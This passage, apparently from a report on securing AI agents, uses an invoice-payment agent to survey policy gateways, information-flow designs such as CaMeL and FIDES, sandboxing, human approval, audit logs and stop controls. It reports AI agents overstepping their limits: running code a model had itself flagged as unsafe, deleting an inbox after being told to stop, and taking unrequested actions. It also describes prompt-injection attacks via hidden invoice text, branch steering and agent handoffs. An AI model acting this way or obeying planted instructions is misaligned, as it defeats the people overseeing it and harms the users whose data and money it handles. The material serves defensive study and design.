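A €12,000 payment with two approvals matches both the prohibition and the approval rule, and what happens next depends on the policy language. In Progent the prohibition takes priority, and Joshi and colleagues report the same of Cedar, a policy language in wide industrial use. The supplier goes unpaid, which is safe but not what the directors intended. In OPA, another common policy engine, they report that the outcome depends on the order in which the engine loads its rule sets, so reorganising the files might change which payments go through. AgenticRei lets the policy writer state that the approval rule takes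 priority over the prohibition, and it logs which rule decided each case.

Any of these languages can give the right decision for these two rules if the policy's author writes the exception into the prohibition ("no payment above €10,000 with fewer than two approvals"), although Joshi and colleagues argue that simpler engines can't express such a policy. Named priorities are more useful when dozens of rules come from different departments and nobody can keep track of all the exceptions. They also make it harder for an agent's authority to grow unnoticed. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that raise an agent's limits step by step until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the limit is part of the policy, somebody has to authorise any increase, and the change is recorded.

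AgenticRei is at an early stage, and the evidence for it is limited to worked examples and preliminary timings of under 10 milliseconds per decision. The prototype checks the name of whoever issued an approval but doesn't yet verify the signature. It also has no tool for finding conflicts before a policy goes into use, whereas Progent has one that looks for overlapping conditions. With any of these languages, the team can look for pairs of rules that apply to the same request and write a test for each pair. In the *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* tests, 37 of 77 attacks that exploited conflicting rules succeeded even with every check switched on.

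### Singapore's proposal for finance

On 3 July 2026, MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with a group of banks and technology firms. It proposes a common design for such checks, with a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and the action that follows.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four components. The agent-identity component compares the agent with its entry in a register before any other check. A controls repository holds the institution's rules, which can come from law, company policy, product terms or a customer's instructions. A "disposition engine" applies the rules, and an audit log records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

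The engine can execute an action, deny it, escalate it to a person, or let it proceed under observation, whereas the prototype in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* has only two possible outcomes. The invoice agent's gateway could execute a routine draft, deny a payment to an unregistered account and escalate anything above €10,000. Observation would suit unusual searches of old orders, but not payments, because the money might be gone before anyone looked.

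SAFR calls for a structured record of each proposed action, stating what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. If the model writes the explanation, an attacker who misleads the model also influences the explanation. The engine should therefore base its decision on facts it can check itself, such as the account number, and keep the explanation for investigators.

According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can adopt SAFR either by having the agent produce the record before each action or by having a gateway intercept an existing agent's calls. A gateway is probably safer against a hijacked agent, because it doesn't rely on the agent to produce the record. If the agent does produce it, the systems that receive its requests have to reject any that come without one. The white paper includes examples from companies including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and the insurer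 Manulife, covering payments, wealth management and work with clients.

SAFR is not binding, and a bank that adopts it can't present that as proof of compliance. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

The checks in SAFR protect an institution from its own agents more easily than from other people's. When the imaginary company's agent contacts a bank, the bank can't see the company's gateway or know what the directors have authorised. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. In November, MAS announced that it would help develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, through which a customer's agent would show a bank its identity, authority and assigned task. Tan reports that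 the bank would then decide which transactions to allow.

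## Isolating untrusted data and running code

A policy gateway checks only the tool call the model produces. It can refuse a payment to an unregistered account, but it usually can't determine whether an amount came from a purchase order or from a stranger's invoice. Some designs address this earlier by keeping the invoice's text away from the model that chooses the actions. A team also needs to isolate the software that runs the agent, in case an attacker manages to run their own code there.

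### CaMeL, step by step

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models, one that plans and uses tools and one that reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds labels that follow each piece of data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out the tool calls and how data passes between them.
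2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the results in variables, whose contents the planning model doesn't see.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and returns the fact in a fixed structure, such as a name or an amount.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
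5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

The first three steps stop untrusted text from adding actions to the plan. The labels are needed because an attacker can still change a value inside a planned action, such as the recipient of a payment. One example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues prohibits sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source.

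Under that rule, the invoice agent couldn't pay any amount it had read from an invoice. The team would have to redesign the task so the amount comes from somewhere else.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to prepare a payment for invoice 318, which should match purchase order 4471. The planning model might write this:

```
order   = look_up_order("4471")
account = look_up_account(order.supplier)
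invoice = read_invoice("318")
claimed = reading_model("Extract the amount due", invoice)

if claimed == order.amount:
    draft_payment(account, order.amount)
else:
    alert_clerk("318")
```

The company's staff entered the order and the supplier register, so the account and the order's amount count as trusted. The amount on the invoice is untrusted, and the program only compares it with the order.

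| What the invoice contains | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| A hidden instruction to email the supplier list to an outsider | The planning model never sees it, the reading model can't send email, and the program has no step that does |
| A fraudster's account number | The program uses the account in the register |
| An amount higher than the order | The amounts differ, so a clerk gets an alert |
| Hidden text that makes the reading model report the order's amount | The program drafts a payment for the order's amount, whatever the invoice says |
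| A plausible bill for goods that never arrived | The program drafts the payment |

The last two attacks get through, although neither can draft more than the amount of the order. If the company buys something without a fixed price, such as repairs charged by the hour, the amount has to come from the invoice. Labels record where a figure came from, not whether it is correct, so somebody has to check the hours.

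The invoice also influences which branch of the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. An attacker can push the program towards a step that the planning model wrote but can't add a new one, so the team should make sure every branch is safe for an attacker to choose.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also tracks labels, but it doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its planning model works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a separate model without tools a question about it. The planning model can also open the variable, but then the whole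 conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks some later actions.

When the system combines two pieces of data, it combines their labels with an operation called a join (⊔). With T for trusted and U for untrusted, and sets of people who may read each piece:

T ⊔ U = U

{Ana, Ben, Cem} ⊔ {Ben, Cem, Dora} = {Ben, Cem}

Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the combination.

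FIDES uses these labels in two main policies. The first can require a trusted context and trusted arguments for an action with consequences, such as a payment. The second lets information leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy alone wouldn't stop a malicious invoice from triggering an email, but it would stop the email from carrying suppliers' bank details to an outsider.

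The design also makes use of answers that are too short to contain an instruction. If the separate model can only answer yes or no, an attacker controls a single bit, and a policy may accept that bit even though it came from an untrusted document. For example, the invoice agent could have the separate model check whether an invoice mentions order 4471, then act on the answer. A malicious invoice could cause a wrong answer, but the answer couldn't carry new instructions to the planning model.

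CaMeL suits routine invoices better, where the team knows the steps beforehand. FIDES is more useful when the next step depends on what a document contains, but it still can't do everything safely. Many of the banking tasks it failed asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

### Six design patterns

A team may not need either system. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can offer them. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

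| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Write a request that leads to the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
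| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer; software or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer about their own document |
| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted values by name without seeing them | Falsify the values |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify the values that the program uses |
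| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence an earlier step, such as a database search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call for each file determines whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included, but could achieve the same thing by supplying a real invoice.

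They also recommend map-reduce and the dual-model pattern for screening CVs. If the system scores each CV in a separate call, hidden text in one CV can't change anyone else's score. It can still inflate that CV's own score and move the applicant up the ranking.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday agent tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

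| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The policies therefore provide the security guarantee, while hiding data in variables mainly recovers some of the lost usefulness. A stronger model recovers more, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

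The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would appear. A real team wouldn't know this. If the invoice team marked the order database as trusted even though suppliers could edit it, the money could still go to the wrong place with every policy working correctly.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in October 2026 with five models, on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They used no policies on data, so only the separation of planning and reading protected the agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, whereas no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Newer models may still need CaMeL, since attackers in a large public competition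 had some success against every leading model.

On another benchmark, about industrial equipment maintenance, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw the data, so it couldn't add a step in response to something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

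CaMeL completes even fewer tasks when it enforces policies on data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL with policies completes only 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori, the system the paper introduces, completes roughly twice as many with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The paper also reports flaws in how CaMeL's software tracks labels. For example, when a program fails and CaMeL tries again, the new attempt starts with a clean label even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. Even if the design is sound, a team still has to test the code that implements it.

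When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs, which avoids starting a plan that a policy would later block. It can also enforce rules about order and completion that CaMeL's checks on single calls can't easily express. For the invoice agent, such a rule might require every draft payment to reach the approval queue before the agent finishes. In a security-operations test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

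In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that unprotected agents look more useful than protected ones only because the usual comparison ignores the people who would have to approve their actions. They therefore counted the tasks each agent finished without needing any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. Their measure seems fairer for payments, which few companies would let an unprotected agent make alone.

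Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document, after which its text counts as trusted. Endorsing an email with a ten-item to-do list takes one decision instead of ten. But a clerk who endorsed an invoice without noticing its hidden text would pass the attacker's instructions to the planning model. The screen therefore has to show all the text the model will read, including any that would be invisible on the printed page.

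### Passing work between agents

Agents that are each protected can still be insecure when they work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator included a summary of the records in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted. An instruction planted in the database therefore caused the system to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

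The fix is to give each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but task completion on the industrial benchmark fell by a further 3.2 percentage points. If the invoice agent hands work to a payments agent, the team should test the boundary between them separately, even if each agent has passed its own tests.

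### Sandboxes and network limits

All these designs assume that the attacker can supply text but can't take over the software around the model. A flaw in the program that opens PDF files could break that assumption, and so could a tool that runs model-written code. A sandbox limits what such code can reach.

Teams often start with a container, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. The program still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A system-call filter limits which kernel operations the program can use, such as starting another program. Mandatory access control tools such as SELinux and AppArmor restrict the files and services it can use, whatever permissions its account has. Outgoing-network rules list the addresses it may contact and block the rest.

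*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without these limits. In 2025 the IBM researchers ran penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a system, on two proprietary agent products.

One tested system was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and proposes fixes. The testers attacked an isolated copy. Someone who could only file a bug report could influence the proposed fixes, because the assistant often accepted the report's claims when they contradicted the code. The testers could also run their own commands on the machine that hosted the assistant, and from there they reached internal storage that held copies of other repositories.

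The developers had relied on three safeguards. They treated a user's decision to send the assistant a report as consent to everything the assistant then did, but a report could contain instructions the user couldn't see. They permitted only certain commands, but some of these had little-known features that could run other programs. The third safeguard was the company's existing cloud monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

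The other product let customers build their own chatbots with tools written in Python, and it ran the customers' code with few restrictions. In one test, the model identified a request as potentially unsafe and then wrote and ran the code anyway. A debugging feature ran code without involving the model at all, so training the model better couldn't have fixed the problem.

Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, but they are familiar faults with known remedies. The table lists tests for them in the container that opens invoices.

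| What the testers found | Limit for the invoice container | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code could read files it didn't need | It can read only the current invoice | Try to open another supplier's invoice; the system refuses |
| Little filtering of system calls | It can't start other programs | Run a harmless program that tries to; the kernel blocks it |
| Unrestricted outgoing connections | It can contact only the agent's own service | Try to reach a test server outside the company; the connection fails and someone gets an alert |
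| Certificates and internal addresses left in the container | It holds no secrets | Search its files and settings before each release |
| Data that survived from one session to the next | The system destroys it after each invoice | Leave a marker file; the next job can't find it |

The container should also run separately from the accounting system and reach the live database only through the gateway. The agent shouldn't be able to change its own settings. When Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in February 2026, its main session ran outside the sandbox by default with all the user's privileges, so a hijacked session could in principle turn off its own protections.

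Limits on outgoing network traffic don't stop data from leaving through a permitted channel. If the agent may email suppliers, an attacker could try to get it to put private information in an ordinary email, which a network rule would allow because the mail server is permitted. To close that route, the team needs either labels that specify who may read the data or a fixed message template.

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Qi and colleagues cite, was a failure to separate outsiders' text from a company's private data. Customers have to rely on the supplier to patch such a flaw, but they can often limit which mailboxes and folders the assistant can search, which also limits what an undiscovered flaw could expose.

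## Human approval, logging and shutdown

Gateways and isolation can't stop every bad payment, such as one for goods that never arrived. An approver might notice the problem, but only if they read the request. The company also needs a record of what happened and a way to stop the agent when something goes wrong.

### Where to put the approval step

In Hsu and colleagues' control catalogue, an approval gate can apply to each action, a checkpoint or a batch. For the invoice agent, an action gate holds every payment until someone approves it. A checkpoint pauses a longer task at a set point, such as after the agent has matched invoices with orders but before it drafts anything. With a batch gate, the reviewer sees the afternoon's 40 payments together.

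Approving each action gives people the most chances to catch an error, but it also interrupts them most. With checkpoints at intermediate steps, people can catch an early mistake before the agent builds on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. Approving actions as a batch takes the least time, but one false payment is easy to miss in a batch of 40. The approval screen should therefore list changed accounts and unusual amounts first, and let the approver remove one payment without rejecting the rest.

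Most of the evidence on approval comes from coding agents, which write and run software, because they ask for permission so often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares their designs. Devin asks the user to approve a plan, while Cursor's Auto-Run mode lets the user grant permission once for the whole session instead of approving each action. Most products in use ask about one command at a time and show only the raw command.

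A user asked to approve a raw command may have little idea what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Thirty-one of the study's 290 incident reports involved prompts that showed commands instead of their effects on files.

Someone approving a payment should see the supplier, account and amount, any recent change to the account, and the order and delivery record beside the invoice. The screen should also show whether the company can reverse the payment. These facts should come from the company's own records, not from a summary the model wrote.

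### Five tiers of autonomy

Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile sets out an agent's operating boundary. It grades autonomy by what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example with invoices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task | The agent points out a mismatch and a clerk prepares the payment |
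| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, on request | The person using it | A clerk asks for one draft and edits it |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with a person approving every material action | The approver | The agent drafts payments and an approver checks each one |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handoff | Routine invoices go through and the agent escalates a changed account |
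| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval, while software blocks everything else | The system, by entering a tested safe state and telling a person afterwards | Small invoices go through if they match an order and a delivery |

A further status, U ("unprofiled"), applies when nobody has specified the agent's limits, fallback or permitted actions. The company must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

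The tier depends on how people and the agent behave in practice. The invoice agent's settings put it at T2, but if its approvers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify it as T3. The company must then test it as a T3 agent, including whether it asks for help at the right moment, how long a person takes to regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

Handoffs are a weak point because people who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged. Human-factors researchers have documented this problem since the 1980s. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

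### Signs of real review

Hsu and colleagues check whether an agent belongs at T2 by looking at how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows the affected resource and the consequences. These figures are easy to misread, because an approver who rejects 1% of payments may be careless, or the agent may be wrong only 1% of the time.

A habituation test distinguishes between these explanations. Software inserts a clearly wrong proposal among the real ones, such as a draft payment for ten times the order amount. It blocks the payment whatever the approver decides and records whether the approver caught the error. The company can vary the errors so that approvers don't learn to look for only one kind.

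Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If approvers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Hsu and colleagues haven't set a pass mark, and they want field studies to establish which thresholds indicate careful review. They also call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. Approvers who expect punishment might reject good payments to be safe, which would raise the catch rate but make the service less useful.

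### Measurements of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

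Anthropic also tested the commands on auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action instead of asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. The testers knew they were in a study but had none of their own code at risk, so people might take more care with a real payment.

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they do consider some requests. But a plan may also give them more to disagree with, such as a choice of method, so closer attention may not be the only reason they reject plans more often.

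Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code started with permission checks bypassed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved automatic approval. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners and found that 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default, but 76.6% examined requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely.

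In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

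The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even though reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the requests probably spent longer in a queue. The invoice team should measure review time from when an approver opens the request, because a payment that waits all day may still be reviewed for only two seconds.

One apparent remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, so a guard that sends five approval requests can be safer than one that sends 300. This argument is based on modelling, and an experiment with people complicates it.

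In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

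Participants in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison between groups. Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result suggests a separate problem, that people approve unrequested actions because they look useful. Every participant in the group who was asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it.

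### What a log should record

Approval times are available only if the system logs them. A log for the invoice agent needs at least the following:

| Record | Use |
| --- | --- |
| One identifier for the request, shared by every component | Joining entries from the agent, gateway, approval service and accounting system |
| Model version, settings and permissions | Finding every payment that a faulty version handled |
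| The invoice as the agent received it | Checking for hidden instructions |
| The tool call, its arguments and the rule that allowed or denied it | Investigating a wrong decision |
| The approver's name, the details on screen, and the times of opening and deciding | Checking whether the review was real |
| The result, including any bank reference | Tracing the money |

The shared identifier helps when the parts of one system run in different places and keep separate records, as they often do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists this fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring.

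The gateway and accounting system, not the model, should write the entries. To make later changes visible, the logging service can link the entries in a chain:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous one, and H computes a new hash from both. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

An intruder who controls the log server could alter entries and recalculate the hash chain, or delete the last entries. To detect this, the service can send its latest hash every few minutes to a separate system with different administrators. The intruder can't make an altered log match a hash already stored there, but could still change or delete entries written since the last hash was sent. A tester can change one digit in one copy of the log and delete the final hour from another, and the checking program must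 report both changes.

Someone can still delete a tamper-evident log, so the company also needs a second copy. It should restrict access to both copies because they contain personal and commercial details. Rao and colleagues note that even timestamps and activity records can help identify a user.

### Alerts and drift

Some log entries, such as an attempt by the agent to release money, justify an alert on their own. Other problems appear only as a gradual change in the system's inputs or performance, known as drift. To detect drift, the team compares current figures with a baseline from a period when the system worked well.

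Suppose the agent handles 500 invoices a week and clerks normally correct 2% of its drafts, or ten. If errors are independent, the weekly number has a standard deviation of:

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

An alert set at 20 or more corrections would then go off by chance only about once in six years. A sharp fall in corrections is also worth investigating, because it may mean either that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking.

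Rao and colleagues identify setting baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. The correct answers needed to measure performance may also arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become available. Suppliers will usually complain about a missing payment within weeks, but the company never learns how a rejected job applicant would have performed. The screening team can still watch for changes in the CVs and scores. A change is a reason to investigate, but doesn't show whether the scores have become less accurate.

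Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Each alert therefore needs an owner, a deadline and a first action. For example, if corrections reach 20, the agent's team might compare a sample of drafts with the original invoices by the next morning and check whether the supplier has changed the model.

### Stopping the agent

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions could work only if the model followed them. A reliable stop command works outside the model by making the gateway refuse every call and revoking the agent's credentials.

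The controls below limit how far a failure can go. Their values are illustrative.

| Control | Setting for the invoice agent | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limit | No more than €20,000 leaves in any hour | Approve payments totalling €20,001; the last one waits |
| Session budget | The agent stops after 200 tool calls or 30 minutes | Give it a task that can't finish |
| Circuit breaker | Five denied calls in ten minutes pause the agent until a person restarts it | Send five prohibited calls, then a permitted one; the gateway refuses the sixth |
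| Stop command | Within five seconds, the gateway refuses all calls and the accounting system holds unsent payments | Use it during a busy test run |
| Rollback | The team can restore drafts and records from before a chosen time | Corrupt a test copy and restore it |
| Safe state | No payment leaves, new invoices queue, and clerks can pay by hand | Stop the agent halfway through several tasks and check the records |

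A circuit breaker is software that halts activity automatically when a measured value crosses a threshold. Auto mode similarly returns Claude Code to manual approval if the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An attacker might trip the invoice agent's breaker to stop payments to suppliers. The team can reduce this risk by counting denials for each sender and pausing invoices from a sender with too many denials before pausing everything.

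Halting an agent can leave it in an unsafe state. If it stops after changing one of two linked records, clerks may act on inconsistent information, and a long halt leaves suppliers unpaid. Hsu and colleagues therefore expect evidence for a T4 agent to cover limiting the damage, preserving important data and recovering fully, as well as halting.

### Why stopping doesn't undo a payment

Suppose an approver accepts a false invoice for €8,400 at 10:00, the bank sends the money at 10:01, and a clerk uses the stop command at 10:04. The command prevents the agent from preparing another payment, but it doesn't reverse the €8,400 transfer. The company can ask the bank to recall the transfer or the recipient to return the money, but either request may fail.

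Rolling back the accounting database could make things worse. If the team restores it to its state at 09:55, the invoice appears unpaid even though the money has left, and the company might pay it again. The team should keep the record of the payment and add a new entry for the recovery attempt. Restoring an earlier version of the model wouldn't bring the money back either.

Hsu and colleagues class a transaction with a cancellation window as partially reversible. The company can create such a window by holding approved payments before it sends them to the bank. If c is the most that can leave per hour, t is the time from the first false approval to the stop, and d is the length of the hold, both in hours, the greatest possible loss is:

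L = c × (t − d), or zero if the stop comes before the hold ends

With a payment limit of €20,000 an hour and a stop after three hours, the company could lose €60,000 without a hold and €20,000 with a two-hour hold. The hold reduces the loss only if the stop command also cancels the payments still waiting. It also delays payments to honest suppliers by two hours, which rarely matters for an invoice due in 30 days.

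### Human approval or hard limits

Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud software, which must accept or decline a payment within milliseconds. Other actions are too numerous, and Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overwhelmed faster than people can intervene. Anthropic's testers became worse at spotting dangerous commands as their sessions went on, whereas software applies a spending limit the same way to every payment.

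Fixed limits don't account for an action's purpose, however. One overreaching action in Yan's experiment was buying a $25 airport lounge pass, which a general spending limit might allow. Most people who reviewed every action refused the purchase. People can also ask a supplier why an invoice looks odd, or notice a kind of fraud that no rule covers.

A classifier can take over some routine review, but it makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

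The evidence therefore favours hard limits for frequent actions and human approval for a smaller number of consequential ones. If the invoice company spends two minutes reviewing each of its 2,000 monthly payments, review takes about 67 hours a month. If 1,700 of those payments are under €500 and match an order, a delivery record and a registered account, the accounting system could release them automatically up to a daily limit, and people could review the other 300 in about ten hours. This would move the small payments from T2 to T4, so the company would first have to change the stated operating boundary and test the safe state. Someone could then check a random sample of the automatic payments each week for false invoices too small to attract attention.

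## Limiting what the system reveals about people

An AI system can expose personal information by repeating its training data or by retrieving a document that the user has no right to see. Its logs and an agent's stored memory may also keep personal details that the company no longer needs. These risks need separate controls. Restricting access to an applicant database, for example, doesn't remove a phone number from a model already trained on it.

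### Repeating the training data

How easily an attacker can recover a private detail depends partly on how often it appears in the training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, in the data for four small language models. They then gave each model the text that preceded a detail and checked whether the detail appeared in its answer.

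With ordinary training, Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details that appeared five times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed only 7.7% at 20 appearances but 61.7% at 50. Removing duplicates therefore helps, but no number of copies is safe for every model.

If someone applies for five vacancies, their phone number could appear in the screening model's training data five times. The team can remove phone numbers because the model doesn't need them to score a CV. But the team can't remove all personal data, because the model needs career histories, which are also personal. Outputting only a score limits how much training data the model can reveal, unless someone steals the weights.

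### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss, so a smaller value means stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the loss exceeds ε, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

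At ε = 1, one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, ignoring δ. If a model trained without Ana's CV would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing her phone number, training with her CV could raise that to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. The factor is 7.4 at ε = 2 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, which in this example is no limit. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

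The formula protects a person only if all of that person's data counts as one record. If Ana has applied three times and each application is a separate record, the factor at ε = 1 can rise to e³, or about 20. The team should group applications by person before training.

Differential privacy is also a poor way to protect a secret that appears in many records. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that protecting a company's pay policy, for instance, would require so much noise that the model would become useless.

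### Private training step by step

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the weights to fit that example better. The standard private method, DP-SGD, limits and blurs these gradients:

1. The program selects a random batch of examples.
2. It computes each example's gradient separately and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C. With C = 1, an unusual CV whose gradient has length 8 keeps its direction but loses seven-eighths of its length.
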